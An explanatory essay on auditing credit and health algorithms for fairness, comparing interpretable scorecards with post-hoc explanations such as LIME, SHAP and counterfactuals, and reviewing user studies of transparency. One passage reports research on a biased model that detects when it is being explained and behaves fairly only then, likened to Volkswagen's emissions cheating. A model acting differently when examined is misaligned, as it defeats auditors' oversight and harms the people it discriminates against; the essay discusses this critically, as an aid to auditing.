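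Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the data from the health-cost study. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, using the smaller model to select patients enrolled more people with high medical needs and more Black patients. An auditor therefore has to examine the target before judging the inputs. Usually nobody has recorded the true outcome, so the auditor must rely on knowledge of how the records were made, such as where the police patrol.

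### The threshold

The bank's 20% limit follows from how it weighs two kinds of mistake. Let G be its gain from a loan that the borrower repays, L its loss from a default, and p the probability of default. The average result of lending is

(1 − p)G − pL

If the bank refuses, it neither gains nor loses. It should therefore lend when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which rearranges to

p < G / (G + L)

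If a default costs four times the gain G from a repaid loan, the limit is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the bank refuses the applicant, whose risk of default is 26.9%. If a default costs only twice G, the limit is 1/(1 + 2), or 33.3%, and the bank accepts her. Of 1,000 people like her, about 731 would repay and 269 would default. Lending to all of them would lose the bank 345 times G in the first case and earn it 193 times G in the second.

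An auditor can also use the threshold to work out how the bank weighs defaults against repaid loans. A bank that refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20% is acting as if a default were four times as bad as a repaid loan is good, and its finance department can check whether that is true. If a default is really only twice as bad, the threshold is too strict even by the bank's own standards, and the bank should accept four of the eight combinations it now refuses.

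The formula counts only the bank's gains and losses, which is a value judgement. Suppose a repaid loan benefits the borrower as much as it benefits the bank. The total gain is then 2G, and if L is four times G, the limit rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33.3%. But a default can also hurt the borrower, by leaving her with debts and a damaged credit record. If it hurts her as much as it costs the bank, the limit falls back to 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, so considering the applicant's interests does not always mean lending to her.

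None of this requires an interpretable model, because the owner of a black box can disclose its threshold just as easily. But the scorecard also shows who would be affected by changing the threshold. A director can see that a limit of 33.3% would admit people whose only risk factor is a missed payment, which is easier to judge than a percentage alone.

### The spread of errors across groups

A reader who knows every point on the scorecard still can't tell whether its mistakes are spread evenly across groups. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, everyone scores either 0 or 2, and the estimated risks are exactly right for both groups.

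| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0, so the bank lends | 800 | 500 |
| Score 2, so the bank refuses | 200 | 500 |
| Would repay a loan | 908 | 842 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses | 146 | 366 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 16% | 43% |

The bank uses the same points for everyone, but it refuses good borrowers in group B nearly three times as often as other good borrowers. This happens because more people in group B score 2, which the card doesn't show.

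Whether this is unfair depends on the definition of fairness. Kusner and Loftus describe several in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The bank accepts 80% of group A and 50% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires it to accept the same share of each group. It also fails equality of opportunity, which requires it to accept the same share of each group's good borrowers. But it passes predictive parity, because the same share of the borrowers it accepts from each group, 4.7%, default.

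The bank can't simply meet every standard. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that no model can generally satisfy demographic parity, predictive parity and equalised odds at once. Equalised odds is a stricter version of equality of opportunity that also covers people who would default.

Regulators sometimes use a looser test. Under the US 80% rule for employment, each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a logistic regression trained on US mortgage data would have passed this test for race, with a ratio of 90%, although the acceptance rates differed by about nine percentage points.

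Removing a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, does not solve the problem, because other inputs can be proxies for it. The health-cost algorithm had no information about race. The loan scorecard has no item for sex, but the new-job item may partly stand in for it if women take more time away from work to care for relatives. Kusner and Loftus point out that even a record of previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing, so an organisation that removed every biased input might have few left.

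*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* measured how much proxies can matter. The researchers used an EBM, the additive model with one curve per feature, to identify people who had had a heart attack. They chose a single threshold to detect at least 85% of cases overall. That threshold detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. The black-box model XGBoost had almost the same gap, so using a readable model neither caused nor prevented the problem.

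The researchers then compared several remedies. Averaged over repeated runs, the original gap was 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term involving sex left a gap of 4.3 points and produced more false alarms than the other remedies. Giving men and women separate thresholds reduced the gap to 1.3 points. Editing the curves and adjusting each sex's starting score reduced it to 1.0. The most effective remedies therefore required data on each person's sex. A US lender could not use them, because Regulation B forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by sex.

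Reading the model did help explain the gap. The researchers could see that the effect of sex varied with age, general health and smoking, so a single adjustment for sex was unlikely to be enough. But separate thresholds worked about as well for XGBoost, which nobody can read. Every remedy also made something else less equal. As detection rates became more equal, the gap between men and women in the share of positive results that were correct widened from 3.8 percentage points to about 7.

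In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that it would be a mistake to assume in advance that treating groups more equally would make a model less accurate, because models that predict about equally well can differ substantially in fairness. An auditor can therefore ask a bank to compare several good scorecards and report how each one treats different groups. If an equally accurate scorecard refuses fewer good borrowers in group B, the bank can't justify its own scorecard by appealing to accuracy.

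To make these comparisons, an auditor needs to know each person's group, the decision and what happened afterwards. Organisations often lack the group data. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, point out that auditors can't establish whether a model affects groups differently without it. The outcome data should also include a measure that is closer to the organisation's real aim than the model's target variable is. If the hospital had kept only cost records, the health-cost algorithm would have passed the audit. A bank also has no outcome data for the people it refused.

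### Ethics-based auditing

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process that checks whether an organisation's or a system's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles. The organisation may choose the principles, as long as they are coherent and justifiable. The paper recommends combining three kinds of audit. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind decisions, a code audit reviews the program, and an impact audit investigates the effects of its output. An interpretable model makes the first two much easier but helps little with the third, which depends on outcome data.

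There is still little evidence about how well this works. For the doctoral thesis *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. Mökander concludes that these audits have significant limitations but can help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks. AstraZeneca funded the research, and one company that volunteered for an audit may not be typical.

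Critics worry that a weak audit can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. It cites studies that found an audit might satisfy New York City's law on AI hiring tools without fully assessing bias. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which offers a more efficient way to test language models for bias, warns that companies might audit only the measures they do well on. A bank could do this with the two groups above by publishing the equal default rates among accepted borrowers and leaving out the 43%.

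An audited organisation can also cheat, as Volkswagen did by installing software that lowered its cars' emissions during tests. Mökander and colleagues use this case to show the risk of relying on how a system behaves while it is being examined. A published scorecard offers some protection because outsiders can redo the calculation and ask why an audit report never mentioned the new-job item. They can't check the group error rates unless the bank also releases outcome data.

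Audits sometimes have consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK data protection regulator fining TikTok for misusing children's data. It also stresses that an audit needs a clear goal. For the loan scorecard, "check for bias" would be too vague, but an auditor asked to "find out whether the bank refuses carers who would repay" would know which data to collect and what result would call for a change.

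### Disagreement about values

One director may think the bank should never penalise people for caring for relatives, while another thinks it should consider anything that predicts default. A sceptic could say that an auditor has no authority to decide between them, so an audit can expose the choice but can't correct it. Mökander and colleagues accept much of this, saying that an audit reveals the values built into a system but "does not tell human decision-makers how to act on that information".

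But people can recognize many moral mistakes without settling a dispute about values. The health-cost algorithm was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it missed many of them. The manufacturer began working on a new target once it had confirmed the results. An auditor can likewise hold a bank to its own commitments. If the bank advertises its support for carers, the new-job item is hard to defend.

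Other disagreements are partly about facts. The two directors might agree if they learned that carers repay as reliably as people who have been in their jobs for years, or that a card without the item predicts default equally well. Fazelpour similarly argues that supposed conflicts between accuracy and fairness often depend on assumptions about how people will use the model. An auditor can test some of these assumptions, and a readable model makes it easier to see which ones matter.

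The sceptic is right that more data couldn't settle the remaining disagreements, such as whether equal detection rates for men and women matter more than positive results that are equally reliable for both. Mökander and colleagues think an organisation should publicly state and justify its choice. That isn't enough to make the choice right, since an organisation can be open about a bad policy. Huang and Grote describe a stricter standard, under which public institutions should be able to justify their rules by principles that citizens share.

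Only someone with power over the organisation, such as its board, a regulator or a court, can correct a choice that fails such a standard. An auditor usually lacks that power, but those who have it can't overrule a choice they don't know about. The directors may hear about the carers and vote to keep the new-job item anyway. If they do, the applicant still won't get her loan, but the directors could no longer tell a regulator that the penalty was an unintended result of the data.

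## Can explanations added to a black-box model do the same work?

Suppose the bank replaces the loan scorecard with a black box that predicts default more accurately, and still refuses the applicant. The bank can no longer show her a calculation she can follow, but it can run the model on altered versions of her file and see how the output changes. Most post-hoc explanations work this way. The best-known kinds are local approximations, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations.

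### LIME: a simple formula for similar people

A model too complicated to read may still behave simply among people who closely resemble one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* to build LIME, which fits a simple formula to a black box's behaviour around a single case.

LIME makes thousands of copies of the applicant's file with some details changed, runs the black box on each copy and records the predicted risk. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are most like her real file. In symbols, it looks for the formula g that minimises

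L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and π is the weight given to each copy. L measures how badly g reproduces f's output on the weighted copies, and Ω penalizes complexity, for example by capping the number of features.

The result looks like a small points table. It might show that, for people like her, a missed payment raises the predicted risk by 15 percentage points and a new job raises it by 6. The figures could be quite different for an older customer with a large mortgage. If the model's behaviour changes sharply even among people like her, no linear formula will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation.

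### SHAP: dividing up the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what several players have achieved together. SHAP starts from the average output for a comparison group, then adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. The contribution of feature i is

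φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected output when only the values of the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The contributions and the group average add up exactly to the applicant's prediction. If the model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, that feature's contribution never falls. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values have both of these properties and one other basic one. But calculating the values exactly requires considering every set of features. The loan scorecard has 16 sets, while a model with 30 features has more than a billion, so programs often estimate the values.

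The formula becomes much simpler for a scorecard whose items are independent, meaning that knowing one item tells us nothing about the others:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the number of points for the item, and xᵢ is 1 if it applies to the applicant and 0 otherwise. A missed payment is worth two points, so the applicant's missed payment contributes 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 if 10% of the comparison group missed one, and 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 if 60% did. The table also includes the other items, assuming that in both comparison groups 30% have heavy repayments, 10% have a new job and 50% have an old account.

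| Item | Her points | Contribution if 10% missed a payment | Contribution if 60% missed a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the group | | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Missed a payment | +2 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Repayments above 40% of income | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Under a year in current job | +1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Account older than five years | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The missed payment is the main reason for her score when she is compared with the first group, but the new job is the main reason when she is compared with the second, even though neither the scorecard nor her file has changed. The first group might be all the bank's borrowers, and the second might be people who have recently had money trouble. Both results are correct, but someone who sees only the 0.8 can't tell that the scorecard gives two points for a missed payment.

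### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a way to explain a decision without describing how the model works. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

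A program finds a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the file that reverses the decision, and there are often several. Under the loan scorecard, the applicant would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment, or if she had been in her job for a year. To find the smallest change, the program needs a measure of distance. Somebody has to choose that measure, because the data don't determine whether an extra £5,000 of income is a bigger change than six more months in a job. Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals may often be more helpful than the closest one.

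These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Researchers call this last purpose recourse. LIME and SHAP are less suited to it because, as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out, they identify the features that contributed most but not which changes would be enough. For example, they may show that a missed payment, which the applicant can't undo, counted most against her, but not whether waiting six months before reapplying would be enough.

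Even a counterfactual doesn't show how to bring about the change. Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals often leave out how features affect one another. If the applicant learns that a higher income would have been enough, she might move to a better-paid job and find that being new to it now counts against her.

### The case for adding explanations

The main argument for post-hoc explanations is that the bank can keep its most accurate model. The loan tests by Baesens and colleagues showed that a black box can predict default noticeably better than logistic regression, though the advantage is not always large. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes tree-based black boxes' usual lead over logistic regression in credit scoring as "material but not overwhelming".

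The methods are also easy to add. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. LIME and counterfactuals work with any model, so a bank can keep its explanation software when it replaces the model. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026), financial institutions commonly use SHAP and LIME to make up for the opacity of their models.

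Many applicants don't want to study a model. Someone who hopes to borrow next year may learn more from one well-chosen counterfactual than from a formula, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that such an explanation might be enough.

Added explanations can also help auditors find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly sorted 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers found this mistake, which is the same kind as the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, without being able to read the model.

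### Rudin's case against them

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it were completely faithful, a bank could use it instead of the black box. If the explanation agrees with the black box for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about one in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about her.

The inventors of these methods accept much of this criticism. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful to a model without describing it in full, and Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They disagree with Rudin about whether a partial explanation is good enough.

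That depends on how people use the explanations. Rudin is right that an approximation is a poor substitute for the whole model, but an incomplete statement can still be true. "You would have got the loan with a full year in your job" leaves out nearly everything about the model, yet the bank can verify it by changing that detail in the application and running the model once. Her argument is therefore stronger against LIME, which approximates the model, than against counterfactuals like this one.

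Rudin thinks an unfaithful explanation misled the news organisation ProPublica when it investigated the COMPAS risk score. ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after it took age and criminal history into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. She suggests saying "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations" to make such mistakes less likely.

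Because an explanation may not match the model, applicants also have a harder time contesting a refusal. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation that a different system produced. If the applicant shows that the stated reason makes no sense, the bank can blame the explanation and let the refusal stand. Rudin points out that staff then have to check both the original model and the one that explains it, because either could be at fault.

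### Hiding bias from the explanation

LIME and SHAP both run the model on invented files, many unlike any real applicant's. One might combine an age of 19 with an account opened 20 years ago. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes that a dishonest organisation can exploit this. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe research in which a biased model detected when it was being explained and gave fair results only then. The explanation would list harmless factors even though the model discriminated against real people, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less during tests than on the road.

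This research shows that such deception is possible, but not that lenders practise it. Even so, an auditor can't rely on a method that works only if the company is honest. An auditor could more safely compare the model's decisions for different groups of real applicants, since the company can't fake the results without changing its decisions.

### When explanations disagree

Even an honest company can get different reasons for the same decision from different explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approval in another.

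The researchers then measured disagreement between six explanation methods, using four datasets and eight models. One of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five features with three in common score 0.6. The methods often disagreed. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

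LIME can even produce different explanations for the same applicant on two runs, because it changes the file at random. A lender could therefore repeat the analysis, or switch methods, until it got a reason that was easy to defend.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. This would reduce confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The paper treats explanations as one of several signals for checking a model.

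### Proof of an error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues show that an absurd explanation is far from proof that an applicant was wrongly refused, even if the explanation is accurate and her intuition is sound.

A decision tree trained on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. Most people would expect the opposite, and would expect two such similar requests to get the same answer.

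If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The tree may have been wrong to refuse the loan of 1,344 or wrong to approve the loan of 1,382. The applicant has proved that the model makes a mistake close to her case, but that doesn't entitle her to a loan.

An odd LIME result proves even less, because a model can estimate probabilities wrongly and still make the right decisions. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and people with higher incomes are more likely to repay. For one applicant, the true chance is 60% but the model's estimate is 80%. LIME correctly shows that the estimate falls as income rises, so the model must be wrong about some probabilities for applicants similar to her. But if the true and estimated probabilities for all these applicants are above 50%, every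 decision about them is still correct.

Intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may have to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, however similar they are otherwise. Because most models make some mistakes, an error in a similar case is only weak evidence of an error in the applicant's own. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that she needs other evidence, such as a mistake in her file, to have the decision reversed.

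The German example shows that this can happen, but not how often. The tree classified only 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have classified 70% correctly. No sensible bank would use such a tree, but the logical point also applies to more accurate models.

An absurd explanation may still justify reviewing a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. The applicant who could have had a loan by asking for 38 more has a good claim to a review, even though she hasn't shown what its result should be.

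### Which mistakes counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals help people contest three kinds of mistake: discrimination, a pattern that doesn't apply to the person, and an error in the data.

Their example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. The employers' system considered the results of a personality test. To build a case, Behm needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. A company could instead have told him that more work experience would have got him one, which might also have been true but wouldn't have helped his case. Even with the first explanation, he would have had to show that his result reflected his illness and that the illness was irrelevant to the work.

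Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A system might reject a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Changing only the Black woman's race or only her sex would miss this. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to test. If a model has no input for sex, changing the applicant's sex reveals nothing, even if time in a job partly stands in for it.

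The second kind of mistake occurs when a model is accurate in general but relies on a pattern that doesn't hold for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the rating depends on his diet. This makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the model is wrong about him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

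Counterfactuals are least useful for finding data errors. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover this only if the counterfactual happened to mention that ratio and gave a limit she already met. It would be much easier to show her the file and ask whether it was correct.

The best counterfactual for recourse is rarely the best one for contesting a decision. Recourse requires features people can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually involves features they can't, such as race or age. The company also has a reason to leave out counterfactuals that could be used against it.

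Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people submit several queries of their own. Behm could have tested the personality result first and then his race. People often don't realise which facts about themselves matter, so a case worker who knew the system and the relevant law could suggest questions.

The organisation would have to limit the number of queries, because someone who could submit thousands might reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. Case workers also cost money. People who learn how a model works can game it, and Huang and Grote think this would mostly help those who are already privileged. They have not tested the proposal, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable.

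### Do interpretable models have the same problems?

People who read a short scorecard directly need no separate explanation, so Rudin's argument about faithfulness doesn't apply to them. But a refusal letter that gives only two reasons is still a summary, and a long additive model, like the one for pneumonia, would need summarising too. The advantage of an interpretable model is that an auditor can check the summary against the calculation.

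Explanations of an interpretable model can also disagree. Krishna and colleagues included logistic regression in their tests and found disagreement across different kinds of model. Applied to the loan score, LIME would recover the points and so put the missed payment first. SHAP puts the new job first when 60% of the comparison group missed a payment. Someone with the scorecard can see that LIME lists the points, while SHAP compares them with an average.

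A dishonest bank could publish one scorecard and use another. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, what the company told CK about her credit standing didn't match the assessment it had used. An auditor can catch this by recalculating a sample of real decisions from the published scorecard and checking for mismatches.

The limits that Freiesleben and colleagues prove apply fully to interpretable models, since the proofs don't depend on the model being hard to read. If the applicant shows that one of the scorecard's weights is wrong, she has shown only that the scorecard misjudges somebody, but she can then work out whether it misjudges her. If the points for heavy repayments are too high, correcting them doesn't change her score, because she received none. If a missed payment should add only one point, she should get the loan.

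With a published scorecard, the applicant can also try all 16 combinations herself, so the bank can't limit her queries or choose which counterfactuals she sees. She may still need help interpreting the results. A published points table would have shown Behm that the personality test counted against him, but not that his answers reflected his bipolar disorder, or that he could use his past job reports to show that the disorder had not affected his work.

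## Do non-technical people judge better when they can see the model?

Auditors read a scorecard to find its faults. A caseworker reads it with an applicant's file open and other applicants waiting, and a board member may see it once, in a meeting. Seeing the model could help them in four ways, which studies often merge:

| Outcome | What a caseworker could do | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
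| Understanding | Work out what score an applicant will get, or what would change it | Compare her answers with the model's output |
| Trust | Rely on the scorecard's recommendations | See how often she follows them, or ask how confident she is |
| Error detection | Notice a wrong recommendation and correct it | Include cases that the model gets wrong |
| Ability to defend a decision | Answer an ombudsman's questions about a refusal | Have someone question her and assess her answers |

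A caseworker can do well on one of these and badly on another. She might calculate every score correctly but not notice that one of them was based on another customer's missed payment, or she might trust a scorecard she doesn't understand.

### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) provides some of the most detailed evidence. The researchers recruited 3,800 members of the US public online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

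In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight details of each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Most people also had a model to help them, which the researchers presented in one of four ways. The model used either two of the details or all eight, and people saw either its formula or only its predictions. The short formula was

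price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers mostly chose apartments that the two-detail and eight-detail models priced the same, to the nearest $100,000. Differences in people's behaviour therefore came from how the model was shown to them, not from its predictions. A fifth group had no model.

People practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The table shows the average results for the first ten new apartments, which had ordinary layouts. The average selling price was $1.2 million.

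| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with two details | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula with eight details | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box using two details | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box using eight details | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
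| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the long formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Publishing a long formula may therefore not help readers predict what the model will do.

People who saw the short formula followed their model's predictions about as closely as people who had a black box that used eight details. Having any model reduced the errors in people's estimates by 25% to 30%, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

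### Overlooking a mistake

The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people could spot a bad prediction. The short formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1.5 million. They were confident that this was far too high, and expected people who could see the formula to correct it more than people with a black box. Instead, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price.

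The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw a formula made larger errors on it than people with a black box, and people with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, produced much the same results.

*Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework that helps explain how this can happen by separating how well a user understands a model from how well the model represents reality. The short formula gave people a better idea of what the model would predict, but the model was wrong about these two apartments.

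In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the bad predictions as well as people who didn't. The new procedure also let the researchers measure how much the model influenced each person:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

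If someone first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes her estimate to $1.1 million, her weight of advice is 0.5. Showing people the short formula instead of the eight-detail black box had no significant effect on their weight of advice. It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a model or to a "human expert".

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people had missed the mistakes earlier. The formula gave them more numbers to look at, so they may not have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms. They had also guessed the model's prediction just before estimating the price themselves. People who could see the short formula made more accurate guesses, which in this case were higher, and those guesses may have raised their own estimates.

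The fourth experiment tested this explanation on 800 people. The researchers left out the guessing step and warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who didn't. With the warning, both groups said $1.27 million.

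The difference remained without the guessing step, so people's earlier guesses can't be the whole explanation. It disappeared with the warning, as we would expect if people had overlooked the bathrooms. But the researchers did not track what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, so they could not confirm that too much information was the cause. People marked the apartment down after a warning, but the experiment could not measure how close they came to the right answer because the apartment had no real price.

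The researchers recommend warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model, and hiding the formula until they ask to see it. They tested the warning directly. The third experiment gives some support for asking for an estimate first, but it differed from the other experiments in more than that. No participant had the option of revealing a hidden formula.

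A bank could easily adopt the warning by having its software flag any applicant whose details are rare among past borrowers, such as someone whose repayments exceed their income.

The researchers could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what sort of apartment it would get wrong. Finding such cases in a black box would have been harder. The formula may have distracted the participants, but they were asked to price apartments, not to look for faults in it. The experiments are therefore poor evidence against auditing a model by reading it.

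The participants also differed from most people who use models at work. They received a fixed payment of $1 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy, and took part only once. A loan officer knows much more about her field, and her mistakes have consequences. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who re-examined a patient's scan when an opaque AI tool disagreed with them, and learned from doing so. But a loan officer also handles hundreds of similar files, which could make her less likely to notice an unusual one.

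### Does seeing a model make people trust it?

In a newer experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, and paid them up to £5 extra for good predictions. Participants had access to a generalised additive model that used six details, including the temperature and time of day, and was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. About half of them saw the model's curves.

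Some participants had to decide beforehand whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Being able to adjust the model's predictions had a much larger effect. When people could change them by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept them unchanged.

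People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 108.8 bicycles instead of 115.9, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably, so their results are consistent with a small benefit or with none. They showed the curves only once, before the predictions began, and didn't check whether anyone had studied them. A caseworker who can consult a points table while making each decision might use it more.

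Letting people adjust the predictions improved accuracy as well as trust. People who could not change the model's predictions were off by 128.3 bicycles on average, while those who could change them freely were off by 100.0. This was partly because more people used the model when they could adjust its predictions. A bank may therefore get more staff to use a scorecard by letting them depart from its scores than by explaining it.

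More trust in a model is useful only if the model is reliable. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people that tested explanations of individual recommendations. People who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. A bank that measured only how often its staff agreed with the model would mistake this for an improvement.

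In other experiments, explanations improved decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed one in which people used AI to help them identify deceptive texts. The explanations were similar examples, words that the LIME method had highlighted as important, or words highlighted at random. All three reliably improved people's decisions.

The result for random highlighting is hard to attribute to better understanding, because random highlights contain no information about how the model works. Perhaps any highlighting makes people more willing to accept a model's answers. That would improve their decisions whenever the model was more accurate than they were, without helping them notice its mistakes.

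### Are simple models easier to understand?

The apartment experiments suggest that people understand a very short formula better than a black box. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared two types of model that researchers usually call interpretable with two types of black box, and found no such advantage.

They used two public-policy problems. In one, a model identified Portuguese students at risk of failing so that schools could give them extra help. In the other, a model estimated house prices in King County, Washington, so that the county could decide which homes its tax assessors should inspect. Participants saw the details of a student or house and predicted the model's classification. They also saw the model's output for a case and chose the feature that contributed most to it.

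People did not do significantly better with the interpretable models on either task. Their average results were best with black boxes, some of which came with SHAP explanations. One reason was that people misread decision trees, despite detailed instructions. When asked for the most important feature, they often chose the one at the top of the tree, whether or not it was right.

A caseworker could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a decision tree for loans checks the age of the account first and missed payments second. An applicant's missed payments may have decided her result, but a caseworker who looks at the top of the tree would tell her that the main reason was the age of her account.

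The two sets of results may differ because the tasks differed. People can often guess whether a model will classify a struggling student as at risk without knowing how it calculates, but predicting a price in dollars is much easier with the formula. Bell and colleagues conclude that users can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works. They also compared types of model, and a model's type doesn't determine its length.

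There is some evidence that length matters. In a 25-person study cited in the survey, removing irrelevant features and simplifying the boundary between a model's possible answers helped participants form a more accurate idea of the model, as did mistakes that followed a pattern.

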